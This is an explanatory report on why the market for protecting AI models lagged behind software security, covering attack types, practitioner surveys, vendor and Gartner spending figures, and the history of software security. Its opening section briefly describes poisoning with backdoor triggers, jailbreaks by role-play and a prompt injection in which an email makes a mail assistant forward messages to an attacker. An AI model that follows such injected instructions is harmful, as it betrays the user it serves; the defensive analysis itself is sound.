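# Why commercial attention to securing AI models lagged behind securing traditional software

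## What does it mean to secure an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers feed examples to a learning algorithm, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples. The finished program then handles new cases. Mail providers use such models to sort spam, and large language models generate text, write code and run chatbots for millions of people. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these programs and defences against them.

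AI security is older than the current wave of AI products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates attacks on machine-learning spam filters to 2004 and the first known attack on a model's training data to 2006. In 2013 two research groups independently published an effective way of fooling neural networks, and in 2016 researchers copied models from several commercial online services just by sending them queries. The lag this report examines is the decade or so after the 2013 results, when few companies paid for protection against any of these attacks, although securing ordinary software was already a large industry.

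### Infrastructure, application and model

A company that runs a model has three layers to protect. The infrastructure includes the servers, networks, cloud accounts and the disk that holds the model's file. The application is the code around the model, which collects the input, passes it to the model and acts on the answer. The model itself is the learned function that turns inputs into outputs, together with whatever it absorbed from its training data.

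A mail provider with a spam filter can be attacked in several ways. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and copies the filter's file has broken into the infrastructure. An intruder who exploits a bug in the program that unpacks attachments has attacked the application. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through has exploited a flaw in what the filter learned. The spammer sent an email by the usual route, and the servers ran as their owners had configured them.

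Model-level security protects a trained model's behaviour, training data and function against attackers, such as spammers, who work through the model's inputs, outputs or training. Vassilev and colleagues use a similar scope, leaving attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

### Six attacks on a model

Some notation helps distinguish the attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) write a model as a function *f* with numerical parameters *ω*. Training adjusts *ω* so that *f*(*X*, *ω*) = *Y*, where *X* is the training inputs and *Y* the correct answers. The developers then expect *f*(*X*ₜ, *ω*) ≈ *Y*ₜ for new inputs *X*ₜ with correct answers *Y*ₜ.

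In evasion, the attacker alters only a new input, so that *f* gives the wrong answer for it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Each one gains the attacker a single wrong decision, such as letting spam into an inbox or making a classifier misread a road sign, which researchers have done by putting black and white stickers on the sign. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques can evade a classifier using only its answers to fewer than about 1,000 queries.

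Poisoning happens earlier, while *ω* is still being learned. The attacker inserts or changes training examples and so influences everything the model does afterwards, either by ruining its accuracy or by planting a backdoor, which makes the model produce a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers put long runs of words from legitimate mail into spam messages, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail.

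Model extraction, or model stealing, requires only the ability to query the model. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a substitute for *f* without the cost of developing the original. The substitute performs about as well as *f* but is not an exact numerical copy. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since the attacker can practise on the substitute in private.

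Membership inference also works through queries, but the attacker wants to learn whether a record *x* was in the training data *X*. Training lowers a model's error on its training examples, so an unusually small error on *x* suggests that *x* was one of them. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing only that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

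The last two attacks target language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and gains some control over what the model does for that person. An assistant that handles a user's mail might open a malicious message and follow its instruction to forward other messages to the attacker.

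Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

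Usage of the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" varies. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the ranked list of risks that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains for developers, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OWASP's definition has also changed. According to the trade publication SC Media, it was narrow and close to jailbreaking in 2023, but by 2025 it was wider and separated direct from indirect injection. Distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection is useful because the victim differs. The person who types a jailbreak is the attacker, whereas the user of the hijacked mail assistant is the victim. A product that stops one of these attacks may do little about the other.

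The same list also shows that the model and the application are hard to separate in practice. The ten risks in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) include data and model poisoning, which affects the model itself, and improper output handling, which concerns how other software treats the model's text. The third-ranked risk, excessive agency, concerns agents, which are models connected to tools so that their outputs become actions. It arises when developers give a model more functions, permissions or independence than the job needs. For example, if an assistant only needs to read documents but can also delete them, an attacker who manipulates its output could delete the company's files, which would be impossible if the assistant had read-only access.

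OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is likewise about the surrounding system. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises it, developers should assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and should limit what the model may do and where its outputs can go. A company can follow that advice with its own engineers and existing permission settings, reducing its exposure to model-level attacks without buying any model-level security. This is one reason spending in this area is hard to interpret.

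### A buffer overflow and a spam filter

In July 2001 a computer worm called Code Red hit Microsoft's web server software, IIS. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Microsoft staff, attributes the attack to an error in a single line of code, which allowed a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed block of memory for an input. If the code doesn't properly check the input's length, a longer input spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the machine run the attacker's own instructions. The fix is to enforce the limit. That piece of code then rejects every over-long input, including those no attacker has thought of yet, and ordinary visitors to the website notice no difference.

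Suppose a simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks any message that scores 3 or more. Training has given "winner" a weight of 2, "prize" 1.5 and "claim" 1, because those words appeared mostly in spam, while "invoice" has −0.8 and "regards" −0.9. A message with the first three words scores 4.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "invoice" and "regards", the score drops to 2.8 and the message goes through.

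Where is the bug? The addition is correct and so is the comparison with 3. Each weight is a fair summary of the mail that the filter trained on. An engineer could lower the threshold to 2.5, which catches this message, but a school newsletter that invites parents to claim a raffle prize scores exactly 2.5 and now disappears as well. The spammer, meanwhile, needs only one more harmless word. A real filter is far more complicated than this one, yet its owner faces the same choice, because there is no faulty line to correct and any change to the learned function shifts its answers on other people's mail. (Saying which answers are wrong in the first place is a harder problem still.)

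Siva Kumar and colleagues found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model. They also saw no obvious way to check that the repaired model would work as well as the old one and resist the same attack, since an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after users poisoned it through the conversations it learned from. Not every company can do that, and it is especially hard for one whose model already runs on devices that customers own.

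Software security has a shared vocabulary for flaws like the one in IIS. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system break its security rules, and a patch is the change that removes it. Microsoft, Adobe and others publish patches on a regular "Patch Tuesday". The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly reported vulnerability a number, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity out of 10. For example, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let attackers run code remotely is listed as CVE-2020-0674, with a score of 7.5. After Code Red, Microsoft developed the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to build security checks into each stage of writing software. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a count of 122 organisations that had adopted some form of it. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

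Not all of these terms carry over to models. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register flaws in machine-learning systems in something like CVE, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to score them. Without an identifying number and a score, a security analyst who reads about a new attack cannot quickly tell a manager whether the company is affected.

### Security and safety

A car's camera system may misread a stop sign because snow covers half of it, or because somebody put stickers on it to cause a crash. Security deals with failures that an attacker causes, like the stickers, while safety deals with failures that happen without an attacker, like the snow. The car may behave the same way in both cases, and sturdier training might help with both, but defending against an attacker is a different task because the attacker can study the camera and change the stickers after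 each software update.

Researchers who study attacks mostly separate security from failures that involve no adversary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as plain inaccuracy that cause failures without an adversary, and Siva Kumar and colleagues restricted their study to failures caused by a malicious attacker. People in industry are less strict. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that they conflated security and safety. OWASP's 2026 list openly combines the two by including misinformation, which a language model can produce without an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's definition of prompt injection includes input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

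When a survey respondent claims to invest in "AI security", the money may be spent on preventing wrong answers, offensive language or bias, which can all occur without an attacker. "Red teaming" is similarly ambiguous. In AI the term covers a search for any undesirable behaviour, so a company that pays for a red-team exercise may learn as much about ordinary errors as about attacks.

### What counts as the market

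The market for model-level security consists of the products and services that vendors sell to protect models from the attacks described above. Examples are guardrails (filters placed before or after a model to block unwanted inputs or outputs), red teaming of models, scanners that look for backdoors in models from outside suppliers, and monitoring that detects customers querying a model in order to copy it. Guardrails serve both security and safety, since the same filter can block a jailbreak and an unprompted insult from the model. They still belong in this market, although some buyers want them mainly for safety.

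This report does not count AI sold to defend networks as securing an AI model. Security companies sell models that detect malware, phishing and intrusions, and customers buy them to protect computers. Counting those sales would make the market for securing models look substantial in years when few firms were protecting any model. These detection models can themselves be attacked. Vassilev and colleagues describe a universal evasion technique against Cylance's malware detector, and a case in which researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of its model and studying that.

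Work that a company does for itself also falls outside. A mail provider whose engineers keep retraining the spam filter as spammers adapt is doing model-level security, perhaps at considerable expense, but no market estimate will record the work because the provider buys nothing. Sales can therefore be low even if the firms most exposed to attack have a good deal of protection, so low sales alone don't show neglect.

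The remaining exclusion is ordinary access control, meaning the passwords, permissions and encryption that keep a model's file from being stolen. Grosse and colleagues also place access control outside machine-learning security. The same products already protect payroll data, and a company would buy them even if it had no models. They are excluded even though a thief who copies the file from a server may end up with much the same thing as one who reconstructs the model through queries. A cap on the number of queries per customer is harder to classify, because it slows down an attacker who is copying the model and also keeps one customer from running up an enormous computing bill. OWASP lists both dangers under "unbounded consumption". Such a cap belongs to the market only when a vendor sells it to prevent copying.

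## How small was the market, and for how long?

Sales figures for model-level security in the 2010s are scarce, so the best evidence that companies were not buying it comes from researchers who asked them. The fullest early account is by Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, whose history of the Code Red worm appears above. They interviewed 28 organisations and published the results in 2020.

### Twenty-eight organisations

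The sample included Fortune 500 companies, smaller businesses, non-profits and government bodies, and 18 of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees. The team chose organisations whose use of machine learning was relatively mature. It spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each one, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Sixteen organisations built models with standard toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten used services rented from cloud providers, and two built everything themselves.

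By the paper's count, 22 of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields (finance, consulting, cybersecurity, healthcare and government). Its table shows 23 in those fields and 29 organisations in total, so one seems to have been counted twice. Ten were cybersecurity firms, and all 28 knew the SDL. Organisations like these were more likely than most to be protecting their models, so the average company was probably doing even less than the results suggest. However, the sample left out startups, and most of the organisations had their headquarters in the United States or Europe.

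All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The paper gives two figures for its main finding. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The findings section gives 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The accompanying table also shows 22 organisations saying they did not currently secure their systems and three saying they did. The introduction most likely counts the three without a satisfactory answer among those lacking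 the right tools. The safer figure is 22 of 25, or 88%. Even if the three left out all had good protection, the share would still be 22 of 28, or 79%.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which one attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), four a backdoored model, three membership inference and only two adversarial examples. The votes total 29, one more than the number of organisations, but removing any one vote would still leave poisoning first and model stealing second.

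Adversarial examples received only two votes, although most academic work on attacks was about evasion. Practitioners worried about poisoning and theft, a mismatch that *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also points out. A firm that built a product from the most active area of research would have been selling protection against an attack that few of these organisations put first.

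### What the toolbox lacked

The interviews also let the Microsoft team compare machine learning with ordinary software at each stage of the SDL. They listed twelve gaps.

| Task | What ordinary software had | What machine learning had in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **During development** | | |
| Cataloguing attacks | MITRE ATT&CK, a searchable catalogue of attackers' techniques | No equivalent |
| Secure coding rules | Established rules for Python, Java, C and C++ | Sparse advice; only TensorFlow had consolidated guidance |
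| Analysing code for flaws | Tools that inspect code with or without running it | Some tools for testing a running model, hardly any for inspecting one beforehand |
| Logging | Operating systems that record security events and send them to a central monitor | Proposals in research papers |
| Detecting attacks | Detection rules in a format that analysts share | Brittle detectors, and no view into the system for analysts |
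| **Before release** | | |
| Automatic checks | Security tools that run each time developers build the program | No such tools in the usual build process |
| Red teaming | Standard practice for critical software | Facebook had a team; for others it was unexplored |
| Outside inspection | Centres where visitors can examine source code, run by firms such as Kaspersky and Huawei | No equivalent |
| **Under attack** | | |
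| Tracking and scoring flaws | CVE and CVSS | No register and no agreed scoring |
| Responding | Plans for finding and disconnecting affected machines | Models too entangled with other systems to isolate easily |
| Finding the cause | Established forensic methods | No agreement on what evidence to collect |
| Repair | Regular patches | No clear guidelines |

Vendors could sell products or services to fill some of these gaps, such as monitoring, automatic checks and red teaming. A company would struggle to charge for filling others, such as the lack of a shared catalogue of attacks or an agreed severity score, which are useful because everybody uses the same one. Software security had accumulated such shared resources over many years, and vendors could build on them.

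By 2020 anyone could download CleverHans, SecML or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which are open-source tools for attacking and testing models. If companies had wanted protection and lacked only the budget for it, we would expect them to have been using these tools.

### What the people building models knew

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They ran the survey from July to October 2020 and recruited volunteers mainly through websites and social media. Of the 1,471 people who opened the questionnaire, 94 finished it, and removing the students left 83. Most worked in Europe, and 59% had one to three years' experience with machine learning.

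The questionnaire explained four attacks: evasion, poisoning, model inversion and impersonation (imitating a victim's data so that the model mistakes the attacker for the victim). Even with the explanations, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them, yet 65% called securing their models important or very important. The correlation between how important people thought security was and how much they knew about it was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Years of experience made some difference (a correlation of 0.36), but the size of the employer made no detectable difference.

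These results probably overstate how much the profession knows and cares about security and privacy. The survey's introduction told respondents that it was about security and privacy awareness, which may have encouraged them to call the subject important. The paper also acknowledges that unpaid volunteers may know and care more about it than their colleagues do.

It is harder to establish what respondents actually did. Up to half had implemented ordinary security or data-handling measures, such as access control and data cleaning. Few had used defences specific to machine learning, such as adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. The paper also gives a figure of 10–20% for each of the four attacks, but describes it inconsistently. In the text, it is the share of respondents who had carried out the attack, for instance to test a defence.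 In the chart's caption and the description of the questionnaire, it is the share who had put measures in place against the attack. The second reading is more plausible because it matches what the survey asked, and it implies that, for each attack, at least four in five respondents had no measures in place.

Boenisch and colleagues asked practitioners about eight free libraries, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and found that very few had used any of them. TensorFlow Privacy was the only one familiar to about half. They attribute some of this to poor documentation and narrow uses. But because the libraries were free, low spending in 2020 reflected low demand as well as tight budgets. The practitioner quoted in the paper's title explained that the systems were for research, not production.

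Two years later, in the survey of 139 practitioners described earlier, Grosse and colleagues found that threats unrelated to machine learning, such as botnets and the theft of computing resources, were still the larger concern.

The available surveys don't establish whether awareness has improved since. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* calls practitioners' awareness quite low in 2025, but it relies on earlier studies, including Boenisch's, so some of its evidence dates from 2020.

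*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) was inspired by the Microsoft interviews but put different questions to just 12 professionals. The researchers recruited them partly through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023 and partly through a message board for their university's alumni. Five of the 12 had encountered a security vulnerability while working on a machine-learning project. Five of the eight who had worked with neural networks picked poisoning as the most likely attack, much like the organisations in 2020.

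The study cannot show a trend. Its figures of 5 of 12 and 22 of 25 are not comparable, because having encountered a vulnerability is different from having the tools to deal with one. The study also reports that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, but the question it cites as its measure of concern asks whether machine learning is essential to today's computing. It acknowledges that its sample is too small to generalise from.

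### A handful of sellers

Change is easier to see on the supply side. Gartner, a market-research firm whose clients include both buyers and sellers of technology, published its first report on adversarial machine learning in February 2019, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues. It advised application managers to prepare for corrupted data, stolen models and adversarial examples. That was more than five years after two research groups showed how easily neural networks could be fooled.

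Four years after that report there was still little to buy. In a 2023 guest article for VentureBeat, Ross Haleliuk, head of product at the security company LimaCharlie, called protecting models an emerging field that was far from saturated. Dozens of established security vendors were adding AI to their products, but he saw much less discussion of how to protect the AI itself. Haleliuk charted the vendors by capital raised and number of LinkedIn followers, not by sales as analysts of an established market would have, and admitted that follower counts were a poor measure.

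In January 2024, Shomo still counted only a handful of startups with a serious approach to AI security (*Startups Scramble to Build Immediate AI Security*, 2024). The four he describes in most detail worked on different parts of the problem. HiddenLayer, which had won a prominent startup competition in 2023, concentrated on attacks against models already in use. Protect AI worked earlier in the process, securing training data and development and checking outside suppliers' models for flaws. Adversa AI sold automated testing and red teaming. Calypso AI sold a guardrail that scored the prompts going into a model and the answers coming out, and logged or blocked the bad ones. Adversa AI and Calypso AI both doubted that anyone could ever secure the large general-purpose models themselves, and had built their businesses on the assumption that those models would stay vulnerable.

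### Next to the rest of the security budget

Gartner (2020) put worldwide spending on information security and risk management at $120.9 billion for 2019, the year of its first report on attacks against models. It divided that sum into ten segments, none of them for AI or machine learning. Cloud security had its own segment, at only $439 million. This suggests that sales of model security were even smaller, although Gartner may have counted them in another segment, such as the $2.2 billion for "other information security software".

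Comparing a few startups with $121 billion exaggerates the lag, though. Just over half of that total went on services, and much of the rest paid for things like login systems and network equipment, which also protect the servers that models run on. A fairer comparison is with application security, the segment for protecting software from its own flaws, which came to $3.1 billion in 2019, less than 3% of the total. The lag is the difference between about $3 billion for software and an amount for models too small for Gartner to report.

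Gartner's yearly totals need some care, as the table shows.

| Year | Total security spending | When Gartner published the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $86.4 billion | August 2017 |
| 2018 | $114 billion | August 2018 |
| 2019 | $120.9 billion | June 2020 |
| 2021 | $150.4 billion | May 2021 |
| 2023 | $162.1 billion | August 2024 |
| 2024 | $193 billion | July 2025 |
| 2026 | $247.5 billion | September 2026 |

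The jump from 2017 to 2018 is mostly an artefact of Gartner's revisions. Gartner (2017) expected spending of $93 billion in 2018. A year later, Gartner (2018) raised that to $114 billion and called it growth of 12.4%, which implies a 2017 total of about $101 billion instead of $86.4 billion. The firm had either widened its definition or revised its base. For 2020, Gartner forecast growth of 2.4% in June of that year, and Gartner (2021) later reported 6.4%. Its August 2024 release, as carried by the news site Zawya, put 2024 spending at $183.9 billion, and Gartner (2025) raised this to $193 billion. The figures are good enough to show that companies spent roughly $100 billion a year or more on security while almost nobody sold protection for models, but a new market of a few hundred million dollars would not be detectable in them because ordinary revisions are many times larger.

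Gartner first included AI protection in its security forecast in June 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026), an independent analysis of the firm's data. That was more than twelve years after the 2013 results. The lag in purchases ended somewhat earlier, since the startups of 2023 had customers before Gartner added the category.

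### Why the estimates disagree

In January 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide spending of $51.3 billion on "AI cybersecurity" that year, and it repeated the figure in May. In August it forecast 2026 spending of $2.8 billion on "securing AI". The two names are easy to mistake for synonyms, but the first figure is about 18 times the second.

They measure different things. In *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, Tarre (2026) explains that Gartner uses "securing AI" for tools that protect models, AI applications and a company's internal use of AI. The term excludes products that use AI to detect or respond to ordinary cyberattacks. Software Strategies Blog reports a separate Gartner forecast of $49 billion in 2026 for existing security products with AI built in. Together with the $2.8 billion, this comes close to the January figure. About 95% of "AI cybersecurity" spending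 therefore goes to products such as malware detectors, which don't protect a company's own chatbot.

The smaller number also covers more than model-level security. Gartner divides it into AI application security ($508 million in 2026), AI usage control ($433 million), AI governance platforms ($275 million), AI gateways ($251 million) and "other" ($1.37 billion). Governance platforms help a company manage its AI systems and follow regulations, which it would need to do even if nobody attacked its systems. Almost half the total is in "other", which the release doesn't describe, so we can't calculate from it how much goes to protecting models against attack.

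| Boundary | Forecast for 2026 | Share of all security spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity | $51.3 billion | 21% |
| Securing AI | $2.8 billion | 1.1% |
| AI application security only | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |

These shares are rough because they divide figures from separate forecasts by the September total of $247.5 billion. A writer could cite Gartner to claim that companies devote either a fifth or one five-hundredth of their security budgets to AI, depending on what the writer counts.

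Many of the other estimates come from companies that sell AI security or from research firms that sell reports to them. A startup looking for investors has a reason to quote the $51.3 billion figure, and a vendor that defines the market around its own product has a reason to define it broadly. Gartner sells no security tools, but it sells research to technology vendors, and its free press releases don't explain how it calculates its figures. Its numbers for past and current spending deserve more trust than its forecast of $7.7 billion for 2028, which assumes that growth of more than 60% a year will continue.

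Every market estimate leaves out some protection. When a cloud provider adds a prompt filter to a service that customers already pay for, no one can say how much of the bill is for security. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance by adding such features to existing products. The free libraries and the work of a company's own engineers add nothing to the estimates.

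## How long did ordinary software take to get a security market?

Software security was an established industry by 2019, 31 years after the first large attack over the internet. Model security was much younger, since researchers had shown how to fool deep neural networks only six years earlier. It is fairer to ask how far software security had got six years after that first attack than to compare what companies spent on each in 2019.

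### From the Morris worm to the firewall

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program named after the student who wrote it, began spreading across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, many at universities and government laboratories. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that the worm infected up to 6,000 of them. It spread through two flaws in widely used system software and through weak passwords. It apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

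DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded that same month by forming CERT/CC, a team that helps sites deal with security incidents. GAO found other problems that took longer to solve. No organisation was responsible for security across the whole internet, vendors were sometimes slow to fix known flaws, and some sites did not install the fixes they received.

The worm did not create a market by itself, partly because the internet had few commercial customers. Federal agencies, universities and states paid for most of it, and researchers on government-sponsored projects generally used it for free. Attitudes also changed slowly. Eugene Spafford, who analysed the worm at Purdue University, recalls in *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (CERIAS, 2023) that until the late 1990s many people thought of cybersecurity as careful hygiene rather than a field of study. He credits later attacks,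 including Code Red, with the boom in security products.

Firms such as McAfee sold antivirus programs for personal computers from the late 1980s, and the first commercial firewalls, which filter traffic between a company's network and the outside world, followed in the early 1990s. By 2001 many people equated security with these add-ons. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, describes how a small group there began to think less about security products and more about removing weaknesses from Microsoft's ordinary software. Datamation's *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, was still asking customers in January 2003 to use firewalls and keep their antivirus software up to date, which suggests that some did not.

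The shared catalogue of flaws also came late. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, launched the CVE list in September 1999, nearly eleven years after the Morris worm. Before that, vendors used different names for the same flaw, so a customer comparing two scanning tools could not easily tell whether both checked for the same flaws.

Reports of security incidents and software flaws were rising steeply by then. The incident counts below come from Olavsrud (2002), in *CERT*, and the flaw counts from CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004).

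| Year | Incidents reported to CERT/CC | Software flaws reported to CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | – |
| 1998 | 3,734 | 262 |
| 1999 | 9,859 | 417 |
| 2000 | 21,756 | 1,090 |
| 2001 | 52,658 | 2,437 |

These figures don't measure damage, since one incident could involve a single site or thousands. Some of the growth must also have come from a larger internet and from more people knowing where to report. But the figures show that a manager in 2001 was far more likely to have heard of an attack than one in 1988.

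### Code Red and the two-month halt

Microsoft learned of the Code Red worm on 13 July 2001, and it infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. On 30 July, government bodies and companies held a joint press conference in Washington to warn of a second wave (Microsoft, *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready*, 2001). The worm used a flaw discovered in June and infected only servers without the patch, twelve years after GAO had complained about uninstalled fixes.

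Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Howard says the two worms led some customers to rethink their use of Microsoft's web server, which made security a commercial problem for the company as well as a technical one.

Microsoft had already set up its Secure Windows Initiative, a team that trained developers and reviewed code, in early 2000, but Howard found that a small group working with one product team after another could not cover the whole company. In late 2001 the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, stopped other work to look for security flaws. On 15 January 2002, Gates told all employees in a memo that security now came first. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the company had faced mounting criticism from customers, analysts and national politicians. Gates argued that without trustworthy products, people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest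 of what Microsoft made.

Siva Kumar and colleagues write that Microsoft halted all new development for two months in January 2002. Steve Lipner, who helped run the effort, told Stevenson that September that the halts were staggered (*Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*). In the last week of January, about four instructors trained the 8,500 people who contributed to Windows. Work on new Windows features stopped on 1 February, and the review lasted until the end of March. The teams behind SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products held their own halts between March and about July, each lasting one to two months. Lipner's dates are better because he was describing events from only a few months earlier.

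Gates told customers in July 2002 that Microsoft had spent more than $100 million on security in six months. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) attributes most of that to the halt. Two months' work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 working years. Since this was mostly Microsoft's own staff time, an estimate of the market for security products would have missed it.

Turning a one-off review into a permanent process took several more years. Microsoft's senior managers authorised the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in about 2004, according to Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it became mandatory for software that handled personal information, ran in organisations or connected to a network, while children's games that did none of these things were exempt. Developers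 had to work out what an attacker might want from each component and how the attacker could reach it, a step called threat modelling that Microsoft's security specialists thought mattered most. They also had to run tools that search code for known mistakes, feed programs malformed input to see what broke, and pass a final review by a separate team. In 2008, seven years after Code Red, Microsoft published the process for others to use.

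Even at Microsoft, one crisis was not enough to fix security. On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread through SQL Server, whose developers had held their own security halt the year before. Cherry (2003), in *Slammer Worm*, called it a wake-up call for that team and feared that each product group might need its own crisis before customers saw any benefit. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, so part of the problem was again getting customers to install it.

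### Who counted the flaws

Microsoft reported large improvements, and the table gives the company's own counts. The first three rows come from a post by a Microsoft security engineer quoting Gates. The last comes from Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, which cites a report by his Microsoft colleague Jeff Jones. Bulletins are Microsoft's notices to customers, and one bulletin can cover several flaws.

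| Comparison | Period counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 critical or important bulletins | 9 | −78% |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 bulletins | 3 | −77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 bulletins | 1 | −86% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | First year on sale | 122 flaws | 66 | −46% |

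Siva Kumar and colleagues, also at Microsoft, cite a 45% fall between Windows XP and Vista, which fits Jones's count, and a 91% fall between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. They did not measure either figure themselves. Microsoft's Michael Howard elsewhere gave a 63% reduction for Windows Server 2003, counting flaws over a full year instead of bulletins over 320 days.

Microsoft produced all of these numbers itself, and the choice of what to count matters. When critics objected that the severity scale had changed between Windows 2000 and its successor, Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that staff had re-rated the older bulletins on the new scale. That is a reasonable method, but it meant Microsoft rated the flaws in both products it was comparing. The SQL Server and Exchange rows have a different weakness. They compare a product with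 an older version of itself, and the easiest flaws may have been found first.

Windows Server 2003 probably didn't look better only because fewer people were searching for flaws, since reports to CERT/CC across all software more than tripled between 2000 and 2003. Andrew Storms, an analyst at the security vendor nCircle, also agreed with Microsoft that Vista's first year had produced fewer flaws than XP's. But he and another analyst, John Pescatore, questioned whether counting bugs was useful at all. Pescatore told Computerworld that the proper measure was which flaws attackers were using and how much trouble customers had installing the patches.

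Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that firm claims about Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) were premature. The evidence suggests that Microsoft's later products had fewer known flaws, probably in part because of the SDL. Even a rough figure was useful to the market, since a vendor or security manager could show it to a finance director. Buyers of model security in 2020 had no equivalent figure, not even a self-reported one.

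### Rules that created buyers

Worms led a software maker to spend money on security, but many of the firms that used software needed another reason to spend, which came from two sets of rules in 2003 and 2004.

California's breach-notification law, which took effect on 1 July 2003, required businesses to tell California residents when an unauthorised person had acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Previously, a firm that lost such records could often keep quiet. The law raised the cost of a breach without requiring anyone to buy security products, and its exemption for encrypted data gave companies a specific reason to pay for encryption.

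The payment-card industry went further in December 2004, when the major card companies issued a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It applies through contracts instead of legislation, and its requirements include firewalls, antivirus software and regular system tests. It also required firms that write web applications to guard against common flaws such as SQL injection. A 2006 revision required online merchants, from the end of June 2008, either to have experts review their web application's code or to put a special firewall in front of it.

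A shop owner who had never heard of SQL injection now had to deal with it to keep accepting cards. That is a much more direct route to a sale than a worm on the news. The dates alone can't show how much of the later spending these rules caused, since attacks were also increasing, but a contract that names a product leaves little doubt that some customers bought it for that reason. (Some recent AI laws resemble these rules.)

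### Starting the clock at the same age

To compare software with models by age, we need a start and a finish date for each. A sensible finish is when a firm with no special interest in security would routinely pay for protection. Nobody recorded when that happened, so the finish dates below are judgements, better given as ranges than as single years.

| Technology | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
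| Network software | Morris worm, 1988 | Firewalls and antivirus become ordinary purchases, late 1990s; Microsoft's halt, 2002 | About 10 to 14 |
| Web applications | First public description of SQL injection, 1998 | Card standard, 2004; its rule on web applications becomes compulsory, 2008 | 6 to 10 |
| Models | Evasion of deep networks, 2013 | Specialist startups have customers, 2023; Gartner adds AI protection to its security forecast, 2026 | About 10 to 13 |

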